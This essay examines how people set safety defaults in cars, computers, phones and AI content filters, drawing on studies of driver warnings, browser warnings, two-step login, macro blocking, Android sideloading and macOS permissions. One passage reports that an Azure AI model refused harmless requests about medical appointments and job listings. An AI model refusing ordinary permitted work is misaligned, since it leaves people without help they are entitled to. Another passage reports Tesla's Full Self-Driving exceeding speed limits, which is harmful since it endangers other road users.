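In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox describes the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". She also credits growing acceptance of these systems generally. The checks cannot separate these causes, because manufacturers changed several features at once while drivers were getting used to the technology. Still, drivers probably did not become much less confident in their own skill in seven years. The increase in use therefore suggests that many drivers in the earlier studies were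 reacting to a bad warning rather than misjudging their risk.

A quieter alert gives drivers less reason to turn the system off. Putting the off switch in a menu makes it more trouble to use, so some drivers may leave the system on even though they still find it useless.

### Speed warnings and factory settings

Some of the cars could also warn about speeding. Of 1,214 such cars, 70 per cent had a visual warning on, such as a speed-limit icon that flashes or turns red. Of the 763 that could also make a sound, only 14 per cent had the sound on.

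Factory settings explain part of this gap. According to the owner's manual, one Mazda model comes with the speed-limit display on and the warnings off, and 77 per cent of the Mazdas still had that combination. Only 2 per cent had the audible warning on. Honda turned on the visual warning at the factory in three of the five model versions that had one, and 78 per cent of those Hondas had it on. Many Mazda drivers may never have heard the audible warning, so the low figure doesn't show that they rejected it.

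Drivers who used an audible speeding warning were more likely to set it to start at a higher speed. Among cars with an adjustable threshold, 28 per cent of those with the sound on warned only at 10 mph or more over the limit, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only a visual warning. The sound may still protect better, even at a higher threshold, because drivers can easily miss a silent icon. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier US test in which a sound at 8 mph over the limit reduced the time people spent driving more than 8 mph over it, and also the time they spent more than 20 mph over.

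A fixed allowance above the speed limit is most dangerous to other people on slow roads. A driver who sets it to 10 mph gets no warning until 80 mph on a 70 mph road, or until 35 mph on a 25 mph street, where pedestrians are common and much more likely to die if hit at 35 mph than at 25 mph. Cox and colleagues suggest using a percentage instead. At 11 per cent, the warning would come at about 78 mph on the fast road and 28 mph on the street.

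### What a parked car cannot show

Observers at a dealership cannot see who usually drives a car or how dangerously that person drives. Cox and colleagues took the driver's age and sex from insurance records, but the insured person may not be the one who chose the settings. The observers also did not ask drivers why a system was on or off.

All the dealerships were in the Washington, DC, area, where people have higher incomes and more education than the US average. Rural drivers might make different choices.

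Within those limits, Cox and colleagues found no significant difference by age or sex in who had the speed warning on, although young people and men speed more. This is only weak evidence against self-selection, because age and sex are poor predictors of how an individual drives. Cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on, even after allowing for manufacturer. Some people apparently keep more warnings on, but the study cannot show whether they are safer drivers.

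Crash recorder data show the same preference for collision systems over lane systems. In *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt report that 149 of 150 crashed Hondas had the collision system on and 73 had the lane system on.

### A year of driving in 1,958 cars

Cars that transmit data can show how people drive as well as which settings they use. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, collected about a year of data from 1,958 General Motors cars, with their owners' consent. The cars came from the factory with both warnings on. The cars recorded settings, speeds, following distances and lane position. When a driver turned the system off, they also logged the alerts it would have given.

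Drivers of Chevrolets, which gave warnings only as beeps, had the lane warning off for about 70 per cent of their driving time. Cadillac drivers who used a vibrating seat instead had it off for less than 40 per cent. Collision warning was off for 16 per cent of the time with beeps and 6 per cent or less with the seat. Chevrolet and Cadillac owners may differ in other ways, so the type of alert may not explain the whole gap. Cadillac drivers could choose beeps but used the seat for about 90 per cent of their driving time, partly because it was the factory setting.

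With both systems on, the typical car gave 37 lane alerts per 100 miles but only about one urgent collision alert. Many lane alerts come from deliberate lane changes without a turn signal, so drivers could prevent them by signalling.

Collision alerts were rare but often unnecessary. Only about one in five came when the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, and the rest usually required drivers to do very little. Drivers still kept the system on for 91 per cent of their driving time, so they may tolerate unnecessary warnings as long as they seldom hear them.

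The share of trips that Chevrolet drivers made with the lane warning off rose from 38 to 78 per cent over the first 10,850 miles, about a year of driving, and then levelled off. The gradual rise fits a response to experience better than a fixed dislike of being warned, which would have led drivers to turn it off at once.

### Do the drivers who drift most turn the warning off?

Chevrolet drivers who spent more time over the right-hand lane line were more likely to turn the lane warning off. A driver whose time over the line was one standard deviation above average had 43 per cent higher odds of turning it off than an average driver. This looks like self-selection, but these drivers also heard the warning most, which could be why they turned it off.

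Flannagan and colleagues did not find this link among Cadillac drivers. If drivers who drift simply disliked protection, we would expect them to have turned off the Cadillac's warning too. A less irritating alert may therefore lead more of the drivers who need the warning most to leave it on, although other differences between the two groups of owners could explain the result.

The causation could also be reversed, with drivers drifting more because nothing warns them. IIHS's *Stay within the lines* (2017) describes a study of 40 teenagers, half of whom received warnings for eight weeks. In that half, lane departures without a turn signal fell by more than a third, and some of the improvement remained after researchers turned the warnings off.

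In the same publication, cars with lane departure warning had 21 per cent fewer injury crashes of the relevant types than cars without it, even including cars whose drivers had turned it off. If half of drivers had it off and the two groups were otherwise alike, the warning must have prevented about 42 per cent of these crashes for those who kept it on. A Swedish study of Volvos found a reduction of 53 per cent.

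The benefit of making everyone keep the lane-departure warning on could be larger than 42 per cent if the drivers who had turned it off were the ones who drift most, but it would be smaller if they ignored the beeps.

### Choosing how early a collision warning comes

The General Motors drivers could set the collision warning to far, medium or near, or turn it off. "Far" gave the earliest warning and was the factory setting. Drivers used it for 59 per cent of their driving time, medium for 17 per cent and near for 15 per cent.

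Changing the setting from far to near halved the rate of urgent alerts, from 1.1 to 0.54 per 100 miles. It had a much larger effect on the light that turns amber when the driver follows too closely, which came on 8 times per 100 miles on the far setting but only once in about 600 miles on the near one. A driver who wanted fewer alarms therefore also lost almost all of the tailgating warnings, and may not have realised it.

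Drivers moved towards laxer settings at first, and the share of trips on "far" fell, but that share rose again after about 12,000 miles. Some of the rise may be because only people who drove a lot reached that mileage during the study. In the speed-limiter trials, by contrast, drivers overrode the limiter more often as they gained experience.

Chevrolet drivers who followed other cars more closely were more likely to choose a later warning. Those who followed one standard deviation more closely than average had 30 per cent higher odds of choosing the medium setting over the far one. The records don't show whether these drivers judged correctly that the early warning did not suit their driving or were rejecting a warning about a dangerous habit.

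When the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, drivers with the collision warning off braked 0.07 seconds later than those using the far setting, or about 6 feet (2 metres) later at 60 mph. Drivers had chosen their own settings, so part of this small difference could come from the drivers themselves.

Collision warnings may also lead people to follow more closely. The teenagers in the IIHS study spent more time close behind other vehicles while their warnings were on, and left more space when researchers disabled the collision warning. Jessica Jermakian, who led the study, thought they might have been relying on the system to alert them when to brake. But near-misses with vehicles ahead also rose among teenagers who received no warnings, so reliance on the system was not the only cause.

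### Cruising above the speed limit

Adaptive cruise control holds the car at a speed the driver chooses, which can be above the legal limit, and slows it to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead. For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (2022), Monfort, Reagan and colleagues lent 40 drivers in the Boston area a car with this system for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the probability that they were speeding was 95 per cent with the system on and 77 per cent when they controlled the speed themselves.

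Drivers chose when to use the system and may have turned it on when they already meant to drive fast. Restricting the comparison to free-flowing traffic reduces this problem but does not remove it. The controls may also have contributed, because both cars had a button that changed the chosen speed in steps of 5 mph, which makes it easy to go from the limit to well above it.

Where the limit was 55 mph, speeding drivers went a little over 1 mph faster with adaptive cruise control than without it. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) estimates that this raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 per cent. The estimate comes from a standard formula, not from real crashes, and leaves out the system's benefits. At their factory settings, these systems keep a longer gap than most people do and respond sooner to a slowing car. Drivers who chose a high speed may also have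 chosen a longer gap, but the study did not account for this.

If a manufacturer stopped drivers from setting cruise control above the speed limit, a driver who wanted to do 70 in a 55 mph zone could turn the system off and speed by hand, losing the automatic gap to the car ahead as well. IIHS raises this concern about the riskiest drivers. A strict cap could therefore leave them with less protection than a looser rule would.

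### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla drivers can choose a profile that sets how assertively the company's Full Self-Driving system drives. The system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which it said had "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, as Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports.

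Some drivers said on social media that Teslas using the new "Mad Max" profile could exceed posted speed limits. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes, which were not limited to one profile. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 NHTSA gave Tesla a second extension, until 9 March, to hand over crash data.

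Speeding complaints continued through 2026. In September, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that a Belgian road safety group found the system speeding in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's driverless taxis of speeding in active school zones. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes and estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles.

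NHTSA treats speeding in the Mad Max profile as the driver's choice, but a driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible. In a privately owned car, investigators need to know which profile was on to tell whether the driver chose to speed or the software was faulty. Complaints cannot show how many owners choose the fastest profile, or whether those owners already drove faster than others. People in other cars and on foot share the risk with the owners who choose it.

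### Rules that turn protection back on

The European Union requires all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance. A driver can turn it off, but it must come back on the next time the car starts. The warnings may start with a light and add a sound only if the driver keeps speeding. Cox and colleagues recommend both features to American manufacturers, whose speed warnings are optional.

US rules will be stricter for automatic emergency braking, but the federal ban on off switches will not take effect for years. Cox and colleagues found that the manufacturers in their study had already mostly removed the off switch or made the braking come back on at each start. Only 293 of the 2,384 cars in the study had collision settings that drivers could change permanently, and 93 per cent of those had automatic braking on.

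A manufacturer might let drivers of a pickup such as the Ford F-150 turn automatic braking off permanently because owners may fit a snowplough or other equipment to the front. Of the 96 F-150s observed, 14 per cent had the system off. But the observers worked from August to October, when few trucks around Washington would have needed a plough. Some drivers may have turned the system off in winter and forgotten about it, which an automatic reset would have prevented.

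A reset on every trip suits a driver who turns a warning off for roadworks and wants it back afterwards. It is harder on a driver with a good, lasting reason to keep the warning off, who would have to turn it off about 730 times a year if they made two trips a day. Some of these drivers will give up and leave the warning on, but others may look for a way around the reset or stop paying attention to the warning.

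IIHS's checks offer only indirect evidence on whether resets increase use, because they exclude systems that always come back on. The closest comparison is between two Mazda designs. In 254 cars, a button turned the lane system off for one trip, and a menu turned it off permanently. None of these cars had it permanently off. In another 452 cars, the button's setting carried over to later trips, and 1 per cent had the system off. Almost everyone left the system on in both designs, so a reset could have increased use only slightly.

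Even that comparison could miss a driver who presses the one-trip button every morning, because the observers recorded only the setting in the menu. To detect this, researchers would have to record the setting during each trip, as Flannagan and colleagues did, and compare cars with and without a reset.

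## How people set security protections on computers and phones

Studies of drivers' settings have covered at most a few thousand cars, but software companies can record what millions of people do with a protection. They also sometimes switch a protection on for users who didn't ask for it, which lets researchers compare people's behaviour when the default is off and when it is on.

### Browser warnings

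In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how often people dismissed browser security warnings and continued to the website. Their records cover 25.4 million warnings shown in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in mid-2013 to people who had agreed to share usage data.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
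| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser cannot confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People appeared more careless in earlier laboratory studies, where between 55 and 80 per cent of participants clicked through certificate warnings similar to Firefox's. In one of those studies, more than 40 per cent said that being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

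People most often heeded the warnings that were most accurate. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while many certificate warnings came from harmless mistakes in setting up a website. It was therefore often reasonable to click through a certificate warning, but rarely a malware warning.

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and the accuracy of the warnings does not explain the difference. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much, because Chrome users also continued more often past malware and phishing warnings, where Chrome required an extra click. They think Firefox's design probably helped discourage users from continuing, since its certificate warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in the title.

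Some of the gap came from how the browsers handled repeat visits. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back at the warning for one site but visited a second site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50 per cent in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome.

Chrome also did not let users continue past a certificate error on some important sites, including PayPal and Twitter. These blocks made up 20 per cent of its certificate warnings, compared with 1 per cent in Firefox, and Akhawe and Felt left them out of the click-through rates. If people would have turned back at those sites anyway, leaving out the blocks could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points by which Chrome's click-through rate exceeded Firefox's.

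Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice prominent and the option to continue harder to find. In a field experiment that Felt and other Google researchers published in 2015, nearly 30 per cent more of all users turned back with the new design. The researchers had also hoped to make the warning easy to understand, but said they had failed.

Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. In Firefox, users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35 per cent of phishing warnings, compared with 9 per cent for Windows users. Malware rarely targets Linux, so its users have some reason to worry less about it, but Linux does not protect anyone from typing a password into a fake website. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks. However, Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware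 warnings more often than Linux users did.

### Why Windows 7 got four levels of protection

Microsoft introduced User Account Control in Windows Vista. It asks for the user's approval before a program makes a major change to the computer, such as installing software. Fathi reported in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's engineering blog, that home users with full control of their computers approved 89 per cent of these prompts, and 91 per cent after an update to Vista.

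A high approval rate can be reasonable if most requests are harmless, and Windows itself caused about 40 per cent of the prompts. But in one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13 per cent of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt. Fathi was concerned that people were approving prompts out of habit.

UAC still helped by giving software companies a reason to stop their programs from requesting unnecessary privileges, which made the software safer even for people who approved every prompt. The number of programs and tasks that caused a prompt fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008.

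Fathi acknowledged that some expert users had switched UAC off, but did not say how many. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reported that on one day, UAC was off on nearly 23 per cent of the computers that Microsoft found infected with certain dangerous malware. This does not show that switching UAC off led to the infections, because malware can switch it off too, and the report gave no figure for uninfected computers for comparison.

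Switching UAC off also removed protections unrelated to the prompts, including a mode that limited what websites could do through Internet Explorer. For administrators who only wanted to avoid the prompts, Microsoft's *User Account Control in Windows 7 Best Practices* recommended having Windows approve requests automatically, which kept the other protections.

Windows Vista users could have all the User Account Control (UAC) prompts or none. For Windows 7, Microsoft added two levels in between, which asked for approval when a program tried to change the computer but not when the user changed Windows settings. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a test of one of these levels with ordinary people using an early version of Windows 7, in which half had the full set of prompts and half had the reduced set.

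People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which lasted at most a day. This happened in about one in 7 sessions with all the prompts and one in 24 with the reduced set. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in malware infections between the groups and made the reduced set the default. The test is better evidence for a laxer setting than a survey of users' own choices would be, because Microsoft assigned people to the groups. But DeVaan did not say how many people took part or how many had infections, so the test may have been too small to detect a real difference.

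Readers of DeVaan's post pointed out a flaw in the new default. Windows treated the UAC level as an ordinary setting, so a malicious program could imitate the user and turn UAC off without triggering a prompt. Microsoft added a prompt for that change before it released Windows 7.

### Turning on two-step login by default

Multifactor authentication (MFA), or two-step login, requires a second proof of identity, such as the phone codes in the simulated bank experiment. Microsoft's records of its business customers show how much a default can change the use of a protection. Each organisation has its own account, called a tenant, and an administrator decides how its employees log in. In November 2023, Microsoft published the share of monthly active users who used MFA at each stage of its efforts to promote MFA.

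| What Microsoft had done | Share of users with MFA |
|---|---|
| Promoted MFA as an option (2017) | 0.7% |
| Made it free for all customers (2018) | 1.8% a year later |
| Turned it on by default for new tenants (from 2019) | More than 25% |
| Extended the default to existing tenants (from 2022) | Just over 37% in 2023 |

Making multi-factor authentication (MFA) free raised its use by about one percentage point, while use rose by more than 20 points when the default changed. Microsoft attributes part of that larger rise to changes in how people worked during the pandemic. But by 2023, the default accounted for more than half of all MFA use, or at least 18 of the 37 percentage points. The starting figure is less certain. Weinert (2020) wrote in *Introducing security defaults* that, by the most optimistic measure, about 9 per cent of business users ever encountered MFA.

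More than 80 per cent of new Microsoft tenants kept the default security protections. The results for existing tenants are more informative, because these organisations had gone for years without the protections. Microsoft chose tenants that had never changed their security settings and notified their administrators, who could opt out or postpone the change for up to 14 days (Weinert, 2022, *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*). More than 94 per cent kept the protections on.

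These administrators kept whichever MFA setting was already in place, so their earlier lack of MFA was probably not a deliberate refusal. Keeping it on may not have been a deliberate choice either, but few found MFA troublesome enough to turn off. However, Microsoft started with tenants that the change would suit and skipped those still using older programs that cannot handle MFA, so the 94 per cent probably overstates how many organisations in general would have accepted it.

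Some organisations opted out without weakening their protection. In the first few months, only a few hundred of about 65,000 tenants opted out, mostly to use a more advanced Microsoft tool that let them write their own login rules.

The effect on hacking is harder to judge. Weinert reported in 2022 that tenants with the default had 80 per cent less compromise than tenants overall. In 2023, Microsoft gave the same figure for a comparison with tenants that did not have the default. Self-selection affects both comparisons. Tenants without the default include neglected accounts, which are easy to break into, and organisations with their own advanced security, which may also be more attractive to attackers. The default also blocks older login methods, a step Weinert associated with a 67 per cent lower risk, so MFA may not account for the whole difference.

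Microsoft could have produced better evidence from its gradual rollout by comparing tenants that already had the default with similar tenants still waiting for it. Neither post reports such a comparison.

Google's figures have a similar problem. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step login, and that hacked accounts among them had fallen by 50 per cent. Kim's wording suggests a comparison with the same accounts before enrolment, but 9to5Google reported it as a comparison with people who were not enrolled. If so, the two groups may have differed from the start because, according to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts* (2022), Google enrolled accounts that were already suitably set up. Kim did not say how many people had used two-step login before or how many later switched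 it off.

The reductions of 50 and 80 per cent are well below the 99 per cent that Microsoft cites from studies of accounts with MFA. One likely reason is that turning on the default does not protect every login. In Microsoft's version, users had time to register, and the system required a second proof only when it determined that one was needed. A company should therefore not assume that a new default will prevent 99 per cent of break-ins.

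### From a default to a floor

From 2013, Microsoft required everyone with a personal account, such as one for Outlook or Xbox, to register a second way of proving their identity within 60 days. This could be a phone number or another email address. Many Microsoft staff had feared that users would hate the requirement, but the company reports that hacking then fell by more than 80 per cent and customer retention rose by more than 5 per cent.

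This is a before-and-after comparison, and Microsoft also made other changes, such as making people replace passwords that criminals had obtained. But the retention figure is evidence against the worry that a floor would drive customers away. The floor also took little of people's time, because Microsoft usually asked for the second proof only when a login looked suspicious.

Business customers have since lost some of their choice as well. In December 2024, Microsoft stopped letting users in new tenants with the default delay MFA registration by up to 14 days. It has also made MFA mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud computing service.

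### Blocking macros in Office files

A macro is a small program inside a document. Attackers used to email Office files containing malicious macros and persuade people to run them. Office blocked macros by default, but a user could enable them with one click, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022). In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove that button for files from the internet. The new message has only a "Learn More" button, which leads to an article about the danger, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. A user who still wants to run the macro has to unblock the file separately.

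The change kept the same default but made the protection harder to override, especially for someone in a hurry who would have clicked the button without thinking.

The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022, according to *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action* (Mello, 2022). Microsoft withdrew its first default block on macros from the web after users complained, and the final version began only on 27 July 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*. The final block therefore cannot have caused the fall, but attackers may have been preparing for it, or reacting to the first version or to the blocking of an older type of macro, which Microsoft had announced in October 2021.

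Later figures make it more likely that the block worked. IBM found in its own data that spam carrying documents with the main type of macro fell by 93 per cent from 2022 to 2023.

Attackers also turned to other types of attachment that avoid the block. Proofpoint saw a 175 per cent rise in these, according to The Stack's *One of the largest email threat landscape shifts in recent history*. This rise and the 66 per cent fall in macro attachments do not show whether the total went up or down, because that depends on how many of each type attackers were sending before. Proofpoint's 2023 report *Crime Finds a Way* described attackers constantly trying new methods, none of which worked reliably for all of them. The block therefore seems to have made attacks harder to carry out, but these figures count attempted attacks, not infected computers.

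### A one-day wait on Android

In 2026, Google began requiring Android app developers to verify their identity. People can still install apps from unverified developers, but first they have to complete a procedure that Google designed to stop scammers from talking them into weakening their protection (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*).

| Step | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| Turn on developer mode in the phone's settings | Prevents accidental or one-tap changes |
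| Confirm that nobody is coaching you | Scammers often pressure people into disabling protections |
| Restart the phone | Ends a phone call or remote connection that a scammer may be using |
| Wait a day, then confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN | Gives the person time to think or get help |
| Allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely | Lets the user choose how long the change lasts |

The one-day wait is meant to hinder a scammer much more than an informed user. Someone who regularly installs apps from unverified developers waits once and can then install them for years. A scammer who has convinced a victim that their savings will disappear within the hour loses control of the conversation during the wait. The wait distinguishes the two better than extra clicks, which a victim can complete in seconds while the scammer gives instructions.

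Overconfident users may be as willing to wait as people who can judge an app, and scammers can call back the next day. If a user allows unverified apps indefinitely, a scammer who calls a year later only has to persuade them to tap "Install anyway" on a warning. The seven-day option avoids this, but people who need it again have to wait again.

Forsythe gives no trial results. The post cites a survey in which 57 per cent of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, but the survey covers scams of all kinds, so it does not show how many the procedure might prevent.

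*Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reported that 79 per cent of the more than 7,300 Android Authority readers who answered the site's poll thought Google's new sideloading rules harmed Android's openness or went too far. Readers of a technology site are more likely than most people to be inconvenienced by the procedure and less likely to need it. Google lets them avoid the wait by installing apps from a computer with a developer tool.

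Google's staggered introduction of the rules may provide better evidence. It scheduled enforcement to begin on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and to expand to other countries in 2027. Researchers could compare changes in losses from malicious apps in those four countries with changes elsewhere. They would also need to count other scams, in case criminals switch methods as they did with macros.

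### Full disk access on the Mac

Apple tightened a similar permission, full disk access, in late 2026 because of AI agents. This permission lets a Mac app read nearly everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. In October, Apple said that some developers were using it in ways that could put users at risk, and that more capable agents would greatly increase those risks. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reproduces the statement.

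Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes the steps for giving an app full disk access in a test version that Apple released in November. When a user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to certain parts of the disk. To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" and then a separate red button for each type of data at risk before they can turn the permission on, which still requires their password. Existing permissions stay in force, and developers of backup apps can apply to keep the old, simpler procedure.

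The folder option may matter more than the extra clicks. Like the middle levels in Windows 7, it gives people a setting between full protection and almost none. A user who wants an agent to sort one folder of invoices no longer has to expose years of messages. But apps can't specify which folders they need or check which ones the user has allowed, as Tsai points out, so the user has to find and select them by hand. Some people may find full access easier, even with the warnings.

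Apple's steps do not include a wait, so they give less protection than a wait would against someone coaching the user. An extra click also seems to deter few people who have already decided to continue. In Akhawe and Felt's records, 84 per cent of those who made the first two clicks past a Firefox certificate warning made the third. Apple's steps do tell the user what is at risk, which could help people who had not realised how much an app could read.

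Heer argues for leaving experienced users alone. He has given full disk access to several tools besides backup apps because he does not want repeated requests while he works. He also worries that Apple could exempt its own assistant, Siri, from limits it places on competing agents, although he does not think this is Apple's motive. After Apple released the test version, another experienced user, Viticci (2026), expressed relief in the title of an article, *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*.

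### When ignoring security advice makes sense

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who reject security advice are often being rational, because the time needed to follow it is worth more than the losses it would prevent. The experts who give the advice do not lose that time themselves. Herley estimated that if people spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, that time would be worth about 100 times as much as all the money lost to phishing.

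Suppose a security check takes 30 seconds a day, or about three hours a year. For someone who values their time at $10 an hour, that time is worth about $30. If they have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $500 to an attack, and the check halves that chance, it saves them an average of $2.50 a year, so they are right to skip it.

The check can become worth its cost if an attack also harms other people. An attacker who takes over an employee's account may use it to steal from the employer or deceive the employee's contacts. If the total damage is $10,000, the same check prevents an average of $50 of harm a year, more than its $30 cost. But the employee still gains only $2.50 of this, so skipping the check remains rational for the employee, and explaining the risk more clearly would not change that.

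If the system asks for the check only once a month, when a login looks suspicious, the check takes six minutes a year and costs the employee about $1. If it still prevents half of the attacks, it becomes worthwhile for the employee as well as for everyone else. Herley's argument is therefore much stronger against protections that need constant attention than against a two-step login that rarely interrupts anyone.

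The risk that full disk access poses to other people is harder to reduce. A Mac owner may correctly judge that an AI agent with access to everything will save them hours of work. But the agent can also read messages that other people sent to the owner, and Apple cited those people's privacy as one reason for tightening the permission. The new warnings inform the owner, who makes the decision without the senders having a say.

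## How people set content filters, from social media to AI models

Content filters, like permissions on a Mac, can affect people other than the user, but how much they do depends on who sets them. An adult may hide violent posts from their own feed, a parent may choose a filter for a child, and a developer may let an AI model write abuse about someone who has never used the product.

### How a filter scores text and images

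An adjustable filter compares the user's chosen level with scores from a classifier, a model trained to recognise certain kinds of text or images, such as hate speech.

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for businesses that use Gemini through Google Cloud, gives the classifier's scores and ratings for one blocked reply. For dangerous content, the probability of harm was 0.95 (high) and the severity was 0.43 (medium). For hate speech, the probability was 0.11 (negligible) and the severity was 0.28 (low).

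The "Block most" setting in Google's web console filters only by probability, so it would ignore this hate speech score. The equivalent level in the programming interface also blocks anything of low severity or above by default, so it would block the reply for hate speech too.

Microsoft's filters for AI models on its Azure cloud service measure how severe content is. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes four categories: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Developers can choose one level for what users type and another for what the model replies.

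| | Google's Gemini filters | Microsoft's Azure filters |
|---|---|---|
| Default for text | Off in recent models | Blocks medium and high severity |
| Loosest level open to any developer | Off | Blocks high severity only |
| Restricted to some customers | Scores without blocking | Scores without blocking, or no filter |

Microsoft lets only "managed" customers apply to switch off the four main filters, and it is not accepting new managed customers, so new developers must block at least high-severity content. Google lets any developer switch off its adjustable filters, but *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that Google's fixed protections cover.

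The strictest level can be less safe than a looser one. Microsoft's definition of low-severity self-harm content includes a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default level lets that message through, but the strictest level would block it, and the person might get no answer.

Some developers may also choose a weak level by mistake. Two of Microsoft's guides call the "Low" threshold the least restrictive and "High" the most restrictive, although "Low" blocks the most content and "High" the least. A developer who wanted maximum protection and followed those guides would get the weakest filter.

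Loosening a filter may not make a model answer more requests, because the model's training can also lead it to refuse. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained that an Azure model refused harmless requests about medical appointments and job listings, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest normal level. Its training could explain those refusals.

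### How many adults change their filters

Few adults use the content filters on social media. In Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024), a study by the UK communications regulator, 26 per cent of people said they had used such controls. Among those who knew about the controls but had never used them, 66 per cent thought they didn't need any, and 26 per cent said they didn't have time.

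Ofcom tested how much the default matters by having 3,500 adults sign up to a simulated social media platform. They chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". When neither option was preselected, 24 per cent chose reduced content, compared with 15 per cent when "All content types" was preselected. In a later group of 700 people, 42 per cent kept "Reduced sensitive content" when it was preselected.

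These figures suggest that adults fall into three groups. About 15 per cent would switch to reduced content, about 58 per cent would switch from reduced content to seeing everything, and the other 27 per cent would accept whichever option the platform preselects. The split is approximate because Ofcom recruited the group of 700 separately.

For participants who had chosen to see all content, 12 of the 24 posts in the feed contained hate, violence or misinformation, compared with two in the reduced feed. Even so, an average of 88 per cent of participants kept their setting when Ofcom asked them to review it after seeing the feed. Among those who switched, 38 per cent were curious to see what would change, and 32 per cent had seen something that upset them.

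Ofcom suggests that many people have only weak preferences about these settings, or that two options are too few for someone who wants to avoid one kind of content. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the trials with Ofcom, says in *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds* that such controls may be "a blunt tool". People may prefer to skip a post or block an account, although by then they have already seen the content.

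Reminders had a small effect. In a second trial, everyone started with all content. Of those who got no reminder, 4 per cent checked their setting while browsing, compared with 17 to 23 per cent of those who got one. Only 7 to 13 per cent of those reminded ended up with reduced content.

People who leave their filters loose may also be among the most vulnerable. In *Personal Moderation Configurations on Facebook*, Jhaver (2024) surveyed 1,061 people about how they set the site's moderation tools. He found that fear of missing out and social media addiction made people more vulnerable to harmful content. This resembles the self-selection among drivers, but a survey cannot show which came first. Heavy use could cause both the fear of missing out and the exposure to harm.

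Mozilla added a switch for the AI features in its Firefox browser after users objected to the company's plans for AI (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026, *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*). In the following months, about 1 per cent of users turned AI off completely, and 3 per cent turned off particular features.

Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, argues that having a way to opt out matters to people even if they don't use it, and doesn't take the low use as a sign that they love AI. Some users may also not have known about the switch. Low use is a weak reason to remove such a control, because it barely affects the people who ignore it and may matter a great deal to those who want it.

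### Teenagers' defaults and parents' controls

Instagram places teenagers in a "13+" content setting by default. Meta, which owns Instagram, reports in *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) that nine out of ten teenagers have stayed in this setting since it launched in October 2025. Meta has also reported that 97 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 stayed within an earlier set of restrictions for teenagers.

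Teenagers need a parent's permission to choose the looser setting, "More Content", so these figures do not show that they like the default. A teenager may have stayed because the default suited them, because they didn't want to ask, or because a parent refused. The one in ten who left the default may include some whose parents chose the stricter "Limited Content" setting.

Teenagers were less likely to keep a protective default when they could change it themselves. In one of Ofcom's earlier trials, 2,403 teenagers joined a simulated platform, and for some of them a setting that hid harmful content was preselected. Almost a third of the teenagers later opted out of their initial default, although none of the posts they saw were harmful.

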